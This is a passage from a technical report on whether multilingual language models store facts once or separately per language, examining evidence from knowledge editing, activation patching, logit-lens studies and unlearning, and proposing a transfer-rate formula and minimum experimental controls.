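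The best evidence for this is a control within English. For 21 facts, the researchers measured the orthogonal mismatch between the original English question and several other versions of it.

| Version of the question | Orthogonal mismatch |
|---|---|
| Reworded in English | 0.718 |
| Reversed in English ("Y is the capital of X") | 0.829 |
| German | 0.826 |
| Urdu | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 1.031 |

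Most of the mismatch appears without any change of language, and translating a question into German had about the same effect as reversing it in English. But edits can work well on reworded questions. When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, the edited GPT-2 XL favoured the new answer for 96% of reworded questions, and the edited GPT-J for 99%. Those are older models, but the comparison suggests that a large orthogonal mismatch doesn't necessarily stop an edit from working.

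Only the excess over rewording is evidence of a language barrier. This excess averaged 0.25 for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese together and was statistically significant. The search for a residual may itself account for some of the remaining 0.72. Repeating the search on the same English question, with different random texts before the name, would show how much.

### Efficacy and the strength of an edit

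The efficacy scores can also mislead, because efficacy compares only two probabilities. A model can pass by ranking "Vienna" above "London" while still giving some third answer. It can also pass without any edit. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL favoured the false answer in 22% of English cases and unedited GPT-J in 16%, while Fang and colleagues found 8% for unedited Llama 3 8B. This starting score could be much closer to 50% in a language where a model knows fewer facts.

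After English edits with ROME, Llama scored 72.6% in German but only 50.8% in English. ROME had scored almost 100% in English on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. About half of the edits to Llama therefore failed in English itself, so they are a poor test of transfer. MEMIT scored only 5% in English. AlphaEdit worked much better, and the next table gives its results in Llama, including the average shift in the log ratio between the new and old answers.

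| Language of question | Efficacy after English edit | Shift after English edit | Shift after native edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| German | 89.6% | 4.63 | 2.08 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.16 | 1.19 |

The edits had very little effect in Hindi, even though their efficacy there was above 50%. A shift of 0.29 multiplies the ratio between the two answers by only about 1.3, compared with about 2,600 in English. Native edits were also weak in Hindi. English edits had about 35% of the effect of native ones in Hindi, 26% in Urdu and 14% in Chinese. In German, they had more than twice the effect of native edits, which is another reason to doubt that the native residual is the right target.

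Gemma's results are harder to explain by a language barrier. English edits with AlphaEdit shifted the log ratio by 13.8 in English, 12.6 in German, 8.6 in Hindi, 9.9 in Urdu and 6.1 in Chinese. They shifted it more than native edits did in all four target languages, even though edits generally propagated less in Gemma than in Llama.

General damage to the model may explain some of this. Edits made in Urdu shifted Gemma's English answers by 12.8 but its Urdu answers by only 1.9, which a precise edit should not do. On the other set of facts, English edits slightly lowered the ratio in English while raising it in Hindi. Results on unrelated facts in each language would show whether AlphaEdit changed the intended facts in Gemma or disturbed its answers more widely.

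Verma and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out shared multilingual representations. Their formulas describe only how a new association responds to a key, so they don't show how the model retrieved the old answer. An English edit may store "Vienna" where Hindi questions barely activate it, even if the model had previously used the same stored record to answer "London" in both languages.

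## What do the model's internals show about where facts are shared?

Multilingual models seem to share much of the process of recalling a fact across languages, but the last steps, which produce the answer, depend more on the language. The evidence comes from experiments that read or alter a model's internals. Unlike fact edits, which show how far a new answer spreads, these experiments can show how the model arrived at its original answer.

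### Overlapping neurons in multilingual BERT

In their early study of multilingual BERT, Zhao and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to know a fact in two languages. It may learn the fact separately in each language and represent it with different neurons. It may learn the fact from text in both languages but represent it with the same neurons. Or it may learn the fact from text in one language and transfer it to the other.

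To find out whether languages used the same neurons, they took each fact the model got right and listed the 50 neurons whose activity differed most from the average for facts of that kind. They then compared the lists for two languages, *A* and *B*:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

This is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.24, so about 19 of the 50 neurons matched. For English and Chinese it was 0.21. Some facts still had similar patterns in both languages, often because the two versions contained the same token, such as "Google".

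Two random lists of neurons would have almost none in common, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a neuron can be active without affecting the answer, and Zhao and colleagues did not switch off the matching neurons to see whether the model still answered correctly.

To identify transferred facts, Zhao and colleagues searched the Wikipedia text that the model was trained on. If no passage in a language mentioned both the subject and the answer, they treated the fact as absent from that language. The model still got some absent facts right, for example in Albanian and Afrikaans, but many of these could be guessed. Sega's ownership of Sega Sports R&D is clear from the name, and a Korean name suggests that a person's native language is Korean. A few facts were hard to guess, such as that *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. The researchers concluded that facts transfer between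 languages only to a limited extent. Even the hard cases may include facts that Wikipedia states in wording the search missed.

### Where language enters the recall of a fact

Activation patching tests what an activation does, not just whether it looks similar in two languages. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run continue. If the output then reflects something in the first prompt, the copied activation carried that information. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses this method on single words that a model has to translate, such as "mill".

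*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to facts in three models. XGLM and EuroLLM have a single stack of layers, like most current models, while mT5 has one stack that reads text (the encoder) and another that writes it (the decoder). The researchers copied the activation at the last token of an English sentence, where the model predicts the next word, into a different sentence. The table gives an example of each test and the output that shows what the activation carried.

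| Copied from | Copied into | Revealing output | What the activation carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation (capital), but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", in English | The output language, but not yet the answer |

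XGLM and EuroLLM often produced all three outputs, depending on which layer the activation came from. An activation from the middle layers carried only the relation, so the model answered with a capital but still in Spanish. An activation from slightly later layers also set the output language to English. In still later layers, the activation already contained "Paris", and the second sentence no longer affected the answer.

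The Spanish sentence about Germany is the best evidence of sharing. The model had built the equivalent of "name the capital, in English" from an English sentence about France, and this instruction also worked on what the model had computed from the Spanish word "Alemania". Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model represents the subject and the relation largely independently of language, but extracts the answer in a language-specific way. For some languages, copying an activation from an English sentence with the same relation even made the right answer more likely.

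mT5 also applied an English activation to subjects in other languages. But the relation and the output language reached its last token at about the same depth, so the researchers could not tell whether it handles them separately.

These findings are compatible with the editing experiments, in which English edits to Mistral carried over to Chinese only 1% of the time, because patching tests whether activations have a common format, while editing changes weights. A model could hold separate English and Spanish records of Turing's birthplace that both produce the same kind of activation. Patching would then work between the languages, but an edit to the English record would leave the Spanish one unchanged. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests an extreme version of this case by patching facts about capital cities between models that each learned a single language. These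 models have no weights in common, so a successful patch between them can't be due to a shared record.

Edits may also miss some of the weights that models use to answer in other languages. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the attention parts were the main ones extracting answers in English, but in most other languages the feed-forward parts of late layers also extracted answers. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT usually change feed-forward weights in earlier layers, so Fierro and colleagues recommend that editing methods also change those in late layers.

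They analysed only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their results describe only successful recall. EuroLLM recalled 2,332 of the facts in English and 308 in Korean, but only 42 in Japanese, which was too few to analyse. Languages may share less of the process when recall fails.

### Answers that form in English

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, studied failures as well. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

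When the model answered a Japanese question correctly, the English answer usually became the top prediction at around layer 21, and the Japanese answer replaced it only in the last few layers. The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer formed in the middle of the network, but the model failed to convert it into Japanese. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer did not form.

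Poor vocabulary alone does not explain the conversion failures, since the model correctly translated 56.1% of the answers from English when Lu and colleagues asked it to. They then computed the average difference between the model's activations when translating and when recalling facts, and added this difference to its activations while it answered factual questions. Among questions where the English answer had formed, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. With a second adjustment that strengthened recall, accuracy rose by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Both adjustments were general signals that could hardly have supplied thousands of individual facts, so the model must already have held much of this knowledge.

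An English edit could therefore change the answer that forms in the middle layers and still not appear in Japanese, because the model fails to convert that answer into Japanese. The transfer rate would then be low even though both languages used the same stored fact. Failures of recall could have a similar effect. In Mistral, only 15% of successful English edits carried over to Russian, but before any edit the model could recall only 18% of its English facts in Russian. Poor recall can't explain every low rate, however. Mistral could recall 85% of its Hindi facts in English, yet only 7% of Hindi edits carried over to English.

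Lu and colleagues' account differs from Fierro and colleagues' on the order of events. In Llama, the answer seems to form in English before the model converts it, whereas XGLM and EuroLLM seem to set the output language before extracting the answer. The difference may be real, since Llama learned mostly from English text and the other two are multilingual by design. The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. It expresses every activation as words from the model's vocabulary, and the closest word to a concept that all languages share may be English because English dominated the training text.

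### Do larger and newer models share more?

Larger models appear to share less between languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, used the logit lens on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of the same answers in English.

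In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English versions were more likely. In the largest Gemma model, the versions in the question's language were more likely from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. The larger models were more accurate, but their answers were not much more consistent across languages.

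On general knowledge questions in 15 languages, the more Gemma 2B's activations favoured the question's own language over English, the fewer correct answers that language shared with others (r = −0.9). The correlation was weaker in the 9B and 27B models (−0.5 and −0.4). Shifting activations towards English also improved accuracy more in the smaller models than in the larger ones. In Qwen 32B, the shift sometimes made answers more consistent but less accurate.

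These results are only weak evidence that larger models store facts separately for each language. Lim and colleagues' transfer measure is the same as Ifergan and colleagues' consistency measure, which can be high without any shared record. Two of Lim and colleagues' three tests measure reading comprehension and common sense, which depend less on stored facts. A larger model may also use the same record as a smaller one but convert the answer to the question's language at an earlier layer. The logit lens can't distinguish this from separate storage.

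Newer models, however, seem to rely more on neurons that all languages use. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They counted a neuron as related to a language if switching it off clearly changed the model's output for text in that language. They called a neuron shared if it was related to all six languages, and exclusive if it was related to only some of them. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons.

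The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in models of similar size. The shared neurons also became more important. Chen and colleagues measured this by switching neurons off and checking perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. In Qwen1.5, switching off shared neurons raised perplexity about as much as switching off exclusive ones. In Qwen2.5, it often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more, in every language. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

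This shows that the languages depend on common components, but not that those components store facts. A model that can no longer predict ordinary text will fail questions about Turing's birthplace no matter where it stores the answer. The division into two groups is also crude, because the formula counts a neuron as exclusive even when five of the six languages use it.

Both trends can be true, because Chen and colleagues compared generations of models, while Lim and colleagues compared sizes within a generation. A model could also share more of its basic language processing across languages while keeping more of its facts separate. The largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether these trends hold in the leading models of 2026.

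### Removing shared and language-specific weights

Removing weights tests storage more directly than comparing activations does. Lizzo and Heck estimated which directions in a model's weights held facts about invented authors in each language. They compared the weight changes caused by learning those facts with the changes caused by unrelated tasks. They treated the directions common to all the languages as the shared part, and each language's other directions, perpendicular to the shared part, as its remainder.

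Both parts seem necessary, because removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, and removing one language's remainder made it forget them mainly in that language. One explanation is that the shared part holds the fact and each remainder connects it to that language's words. An unlearning method that changed only the connection to Spanish would have a transfer rate near zero, even though Spanish and English used the same stored fact.

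The paper is unclear about how much general damage the removal did. Its abstract says that removing the shared part "harms all languages", but the main text reports that the model kept strong utility (its score for general ability) in every language. The two statements agree if "harms" refers only to forgetting the targeted facts. If it refers to general ability, that damage could explain some of the forgetting. Lizzo and Heck present these results only in a chart, which makes the effect sizes hard to check. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the forgetting comes simply from losing that many directions.

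### Suppression or erasure

Unlearning could erase a fact from the weights or suppress the answer while leaving the fact in place. If unlearning in English erases a fact and the model can no longer recall it in German either, the two languages probably used the same stored copy. If unlearning only suppresses the answer, the two languages may share the suppression but not the stored copy.

Xiang and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, before any unlearning, they let the models answer in the language in which the models had learned the facts. This raised the English-taught Qwen model's score on German questions by 61 points, closing about three quarters of the gap to its score on English questions.

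Xiang and colleagues conclude that models form similar representations across languages but have trouble producing the answer. This explains the German result well, but not the results for the model that had learned the facts in Chinese. That model scored 82 on Chinese questions. When the questions were in the other four languages, answering in Chinese raised its scores by only 10 to 12 points, less than a fifth of the gap to its Chinese score. It could not access most of its knowledge from those questions, whether it answered in the question's language or in Chinese.

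They then compared the model's activations for the same questions before and after unlearning. The activations stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer. This suggests that unlearning left the earlier steps of recall largely intact.

However, the measure they used, cosine similarity, can hide important differences. In these models, even unrelated questions have very similar activations, so a small drop in similarity may matter. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar activations don't prove that a model retrieves the same facts. They also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. By layer 10, the activations for Chinese questions after unlearning were clearly separate from those before it. Unlearning may therefore affect earlier layers more than the cosine results suggest.

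The same plots showed that unlearning did not return the activations to where they were before the model was trained on any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the knowledge remains. But the unlearned model still contained facts about 198 other authors, so its activations should differ from the original model's even if the facts about the other two were completely erased. A better comparison would be a model trained on only those 198.

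The strongest evidence that unlearning suppresses facts rather than erasing them comes from reversing its effect. Xiang and colleagues used English questions about other authors to estimate the direction in which unlearning shifts a model's activations. Counteracting this shift restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, far more than random directions did. The direction was estimated without using the forgotten facts, so the models must still have held much of what they had appeared to forget.

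The researchers tuned the strength of this correction on the forget set, so the 50% and 90% figures are best cases. Someone who could not check the results against the forgotten facts would probably recover less. The best case still helps show whether facts were erased, because a fact that returns without retraining was still in the model. The half that did not return in Qwen may be gone, or this method may be unable to recover it.

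The English direction also restored some of the lost knowledge in the other languages, and a direction computed from Chinese questions worked about as well. Unlearning therefore seems to produce a similar shift across languages, much as languages share a refusal direction. This makes unlearning a less reliable test of whether languages share stored facts. For example, in the Qwen model that had learned the facts only in Turkish, English unlearning removed 55 of its 99 points in Turkish. But the model could still store those facts if unlearning only suppressed answers about certain names across languages.

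Suppression can't explain edits that carry over to another language, because the model gives a new answer instead of withholding the old one. When editing a fact in Spanish makes Mistral give the new answer in English, the two languages must share at least part of the route to that answer. Edits are therefore better evidence of a shared route than unlearning, although the edit itself may create that route.

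### Invented facts and facts from pretraining

The removal and steering experiments used invented facts, while the studies by Zhao, Fierro and Lu and their colleagues used real facts from pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, on a large body of text. A real fact may appear thousands of times in different contexts in that text, so a model could store it differently from a fact learned from 20 questions about an invented author. If the two sets of findings disagree, the cause could be either the method or the kind of fact.

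Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied real facts with some of the control that invented facts offer. They took a model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 chosen facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. If the model then answered correctly in Persian, it had either transferred the fact from English or guessed.

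The model had to choose between the right answer and four alternatives, which were plausible so as to limit guessing. For the birthplace of an Iranian, for example, the wrong answers were other large Iranian cities. A large majority of the facts that the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Transfer appeared much greater when the wrong answers were chosen at random, because the model could often find the right one by loosely associating a name with a region. Facts about Persian-related subjects, which were rare in the English text, hardly transferred at all.

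Removing every mention of a person also prevents the model from learning how Persian spells the name. To separate the effect of missing names from that of missing facts, Oji and colleagues trained another version after replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones containing the same names. They also found that removing only the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer left enough clues for the model to learn some facts from Persian. Zhao and colleagues had judged whether a fact was present in Wikipedia by whether its subject and answer appeared together, so they may have overestimated transfer.

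The limited transfer agrees with Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts did not carry over between two copies of English with different token numbers. It also shows that low transfer doesn't occur only with invented facts or editing methods. But Oji and colleagues' model had 572 million parameters, compared with EuroLLM's 9 billion, and English and Persian use different scripts. Facts may transfer more in larger models or between more similar languages.

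Their experiment tests whether a model can recall a fact in Persian after being trained on it only in English, whereas the patching experiments by Fierro and colleagues studied facts that their models could already recall in both languages. A model may need Persian text to learn how to answer a question in Persian and still answer it using part of what it stored from English text.

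## Can a transfer rate distinguish shared from separate storage?

A transfer rate alone can't distinguish shared from separate storage, because a change made in one language can miss a record that two languages share, or affect both records when they are separate. Lizzo and Heck still argue that any forgetting in languages not used in the unlearning implies that facts are stored in regions of the network that languages share. A formula original to this report shows what that inference assumes.

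### A formula for the transfer rate

Suppose a language model knows the same facts in the source and target languages. It stores a share *s* of them once, for both languages, and keeps separate records of the rest. Researchers then change the facts in the source language. If the model stores a fact once, the change reaches the shared record, and so appears in the target language, with probability *h*. If the records are separate, the change may still spill over into the target language, for example through general damage, and it does so with probability *g*. The expected transfer rate is

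*T* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*g*

Very different models can have the same transfer rate of 0.3:

| Share of facts stored once (*s*) | Chance of reaching a shared record (*h*) | Chance of spill-over (*g*) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | The rate equals the share of facts stored once |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | The languages share every fact, but most changes miss the record |
| 0 | Any value | 0.3 | The languages share nothing, and all the transfer is spill-over |

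If researchers measure *h* and *g* separately, they can solve for the share:

*s* = (*T* − *g*) ÷ (*h* − *g*)

With *T* = 0.3, *h* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1, the share is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. This result is sensitive to errors in *h* and *g*. If *h* were really 0.5, the share would be 0.5, and if *g* were really 0.25, it would be about 0.09.

The larger the difference between *h* and *g*, the more a transfer rate can reveal about storage. When *h* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.1, storing another 10% of facts once instead of separately raises the transfer rate by 7 points. When they are 0.4 and 0.3, it raises the rate by only 1 point, and when they are equal, the rate carries no information about storage.

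Lizzo and Heck's inference therefore holds only if there is no spill-over. A weaker version holds even with some spill-over. If *g* is at most 0.1, a transfer rate of 0.3 implies that the model stores at least 22% of the facts once, and a rate of 0.9 implies at least 89%. Low rates are less informative. Even without spill-over, a rate of 0.05 could mean that the model stores 5% of the facts once and every change to them gets through, or that it stores all of them once and 5% of changes get through.

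The formula treats each fact as either fully shared or fully separate, so it doesn't describe a model in which languages share the core of a fact but each connect to it differently.

### Estimating how often a change reaches a shared record

Rewording the question in the source language gives a rough estimate of *h*. If an edit has changed the stored birthplace of Alan Turing, it should change the answer however the English question is phrased. In Ifergan and colleagues' tests on Mistral, successful English edits changed the answer for 57% of English wordings. If we take 0.57 as *h* and assume no spill-over, the earlier rates for Spanish (41%), Russian (15%) and Chinese (1%) imply that English shares 72% of the edited facts with Spanish, 26% with Russian and 2% with Chinese.

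The estimate depends on which rewordings researchers choose. Skow and colleagues tested 25 types of rewording. In one example, after unlearning, the model still gave the correct name of an author born in Baku a probability of 0.827 when the prompt was a direct request, and 0.621 when it was a reordered question. Questions with modal verbs, such as "can" or "could", left the right answer most accessible in all three model families.

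Testing with paraphrases overestimates *h* when a change affects only output in the source language. Suppose unlearning leaves a shared record intact and only stops the model from writing the answer in English. Every English paraphrase then fails, so *h* appears to be 1 when it is really 0. The German answers don't change, so *T* is 0, and the formula gives a share of 0 even if the model stores every fact once. This is a realistic risk, because Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changes the later layers.

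Paraphrases also can't reveal obstacles that arise only in the target language. Verma and colleagues found that the Hindi version of a name triggered an English edit far more weakly than the German version did. An English rewording usually keeps the English name, so it doesn't test whether the name's form in another language triggers the edit.

Varying the languages of the question and the answer separately helps with the first problem. Skow and colleagues taught models invented facts in one language at a time. Training raised the average probability of the right answer by 0.82 when both question and answer were in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in producing the answer in the other language. Researchers could run a similar test after a model unlearns a fact in English, by asking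 about the fact in English and requesting the answer in German. If the model then answered correctly, the unlearning had probably blocked only the English output.

These models also allow a more direct estimate of *h*. Each learned the facts in only one language, so there was no second record to find and *s* is effectively 1. The table shows how much of the models' access to the facts each of three methods removed, measured against models that never learned them.

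| Unlearning method | Question and answer in the language of unlearning | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes the facts to be forgotten. Skow and colleagues stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the model's access to those facts in the language used for unlearning, so differences in how strongly the runs unlearned in that language can't explain the results. Someone who treated RMU's 64% transfer rate as the share of facts stored once would conclude that about a third had separate records, when none did.

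The percentages for other languages are uncertain because the models had gained so little access in those languages to begin with. Gradient difference also made the right answers less likely than in models that had never learned them, so its 111% probably includes some damage.

### Estimating spill-over

Matched retained facts can provide an estimate of *g*, as in the selective transfer rates calculated earlier from *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

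But testing retained facts doesn't detect spill-over that affects only the targeted fact. An edit may carry over only because two languages spell a name alike, and unlearning may teach the model to answer "I don't know" whenever it sees a particular name. In both cases, the estimate of *g* from retained facts would be near zero, and the formula would overstate how much the languages share. Overstating *h* would make the formula understate it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

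Spill-over also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less entangled representations balanced forgetting and retention better under all three algorithms. A difference in raw transfer rates between two models could therefore reflect how strongly unrelated facts interfere with each other, rather than how much storage the languages share.

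### What asymmetric transfer implies

In Mistral, 66% of successful Spanish edits carried over to English, but only 41% of successful English edits carried over to Spanish. If two languages share the records of 200 facts, they share the same 200 in both directions, so this overlap alone can't produce different transfer rates when researchers test the same facts both ways. The gap therefore doesn't establish that either language depends more on the other.

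One possible cause of the difference between directions is that the researchers tested different facts in each language. Suppose a model knows 400 facts in English and 100 in Russian, and stores 80 of them once for both languages. Even if every change succeeds and affects only the fact it targets, 80% of changes made in Russian will carry over to English, but only 20% of changes made in English will carry over to Russian.

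The same arithmetic affects consistency between unedited answers. Ifergan and colleagues report that a model that knows a fact in a language with Cyrillic script has roughly a 40% to 60% chance of knowing it in one with Latin script, compared with 10% to 20% in the other direction. They suggest that facts transfer more easily from Cyrillic to Latin. But both percentages have the same numerator, the number of facts known in both languages, so the ratio between them reflects how many facts the model knows in each language, not the direction of transfer.

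Differences in *h* can also make transfer asymmetric. Suppose a model stores 60% of facts once and nothing spills over. If changes made in English reach the shared record 90% of the time and changes made in Hindi reach it 30% of the time, the transfer rates are 54% from English and 18% from Hindi. Lizzo and Heck attribute the asymmetry in their results to the larger amount of English in the training data, which could make *h* higher for English.

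Under the ROME formula, even the same pair of keys can give unequal results, depending on which language is edited. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the English key was (2, 0) and the Hindi key was (0.4, 3). An English edit acts on the Hindi key with a strength of 0.8 ÷ 4, or 0.20. A Hindi edit acts on the English key with a strength of 0.8 ÷ 9.16, or 0.09. The strengths differ because ROME divides the overlap between the keys, 0.8 in both cases, by the squared length of the source key.

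Finally, *g* may differ because unlearning did more damage in one direction. Both *h* and *g* can vary with the unlearning method, which could explain why the asymmetry in Farashah and colleagues' experiments reversed between methods.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Edits often succeed in layers other than those where the fact seems to be stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, which disturbs and restores activations and had guided the design of ROME. They then edited the facts in different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

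Edits generally did not work better in the layers where tracing found the fact, although they should have if they worked by replacing the old record. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change.

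Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on variants of the task, including erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Two languages could share the original record of a fact and still have a low transfer rate, because an English edit may override that record from weights that Hindi questions barely activate. Languages could also have separate original records but a high transfer rate, if their processing becomes similar before it reaches the edited layer.

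Causal tracing might be bad at locating facts. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose the location themselves in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They taught models facts about invented authors while updating only a random 10% of the weight vectors that feed-forward layers use to write information into the activations. They then made the models unlearn the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Targeting the right vectors did not significantly improve the balance between forgetting and retention for any of four methods in either of two models.

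Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem for truthfulness, which is a behaviour rather than a fact. A simple intervention on 16 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) worked much better on heads that seemed to encode truthfulness than on random ones. But the advantage disappeared when they optimised the intervention for each set of heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own to make the model about as truthful as tuning all of them did. They conclude that successful edits provide little or no evidence about location.

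Where a change is made may still affect how well it lasts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. But when they edited the layers that look up facts about a subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, the changes held up better in multiple-choice questions and after they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half.

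*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning targets the weights that store a fact, and whether the fact can be recovered afterwards. The researchers trained models on the personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to its own randomly chosen 5% of the trainable weights. The unlearning method SimNPO suppressed the details well, but it scored only 0.515 for targeting the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the models revealed fewer of the supposedly forgotten email addresses if the unlearning had targeted the right weights, but SimNPO resisted recovery of phone numbers and driving licence numbers as well as the restricted method did.

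Unlike Lee and colleagues, Boglioni and colleagues found that targeting the right location also improved the immediate results. The two experiments used different models, facts and sizes of unit to define a location, so it is unclear which difference matters. But both show that unlearning can look successful without targeting the weights that hold the facts. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this for knowledge learned in ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameters that the paper had linked to particular concepts, whereas removing those parameters directly also removed the knowledge.

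### Forgetting in tested questions

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model fails a particular set of questions, from information inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by a specified range of methods. An access path is one way of reaching the information, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a deliberate attack.

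Their example comes from their earlier study, where unlearning in English carried over in Llama 3 to Hindi written in Latin letters but not to Hindi written in Devanagari, so a test without Devanagari would have missed the failure. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the failure, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the Devanagari examples they checked and 94.25% of those in Latin letters.

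If a model fails even one test of unlearning, the information is still accessible, but no number of passed tests can prove that it is gone. Lizzo and Heck propose testing at three levels: the original questions, versions with the same meaning, and deliberate attempts at recovery, including retraining. Testing for transfer between languages belongs to the second level. Even a transfer rate of 100% could come from suppression that both languages share.

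This weakens their earlier argument that forgetting in other languages implies shared storage. Their experiment removing shared and language-specific weights is better evidence, because they intervened on a part of the network that they had identified separately. The new paper's argument is mainly about privacy, and its evidence comes from testing one unlearning method on invented facts in five languages.

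### The case for using transfer rates

Despite these problems, transfer rates have a major advantage over comparing answers or activations, because they show the effect of an intervention. They are also easy to measure. Researchers need matching questions in two languages and a way to change the model, but they don't have to identify what individual neurons or layers do. This allowed Skow and colleagues to study 287 unlearned models and 174 combinations of language and script. The same questions also work for models with different internal structures, whose neurons and layers have no obvious counterparts. Comparisons between models are still fair only if researchers account for differences in starting knowledge, *h* and *g*.

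The ranking of language pairs can be fairly stable across editing methods, and Ifergan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87. The size of the effect is less stable, especially in unlearning, where the results for SimNPO and RMU differ by 18 points even though no fact had a separate record.

The strongest evidence comes from edits that install a false answer. In Mistral, 31% of successful Russian edits carried over to English despite the different script. If spill-over was at most 5%, the formula implies that the languages shared at least 27% of the edited facts. Given Hase and colleagues' findings, "shared" here means only that both languages use the edited weights, which may not be where the model stored the old answer.

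### Minimum controls

A study that uses transfer rates to judge how a model stores facts needs at least the following controls:

1. Test the same facts in both directions, and use only facts that the model can recall in both languages before the change. Judge answers by meaning, and track each fact as well as the average.
2. Measure a baseline. For unlearning, this is the score of a model that never learned the facts. For edits, it is how often the unedited model gives the new answer.
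3. Compare methods at the same amount of change in the source language, so that a stronger change doesn't look like greater sharing.
4. Estimate *h* with several kinds of rewording in the source language. Include questions in the source language that require an answer in the target language.
5. Estimate *g* with matched and unrelated retained facts in every target language. Include names that the two languages spell differently.
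6. Make the same change directly in the target language, to check that the method works there.
7. Repeat the test with at least two methods that change the model in different ways.
8. After unlearning, try to recover the facts by steering the model's activations or retraining it on other facts.
9. Test the whole procedure on invented facts that the model learned in only one language, where there is no separate record to find. Then report the range of *s* that fits the measured values of *T*, *h* and *g*.
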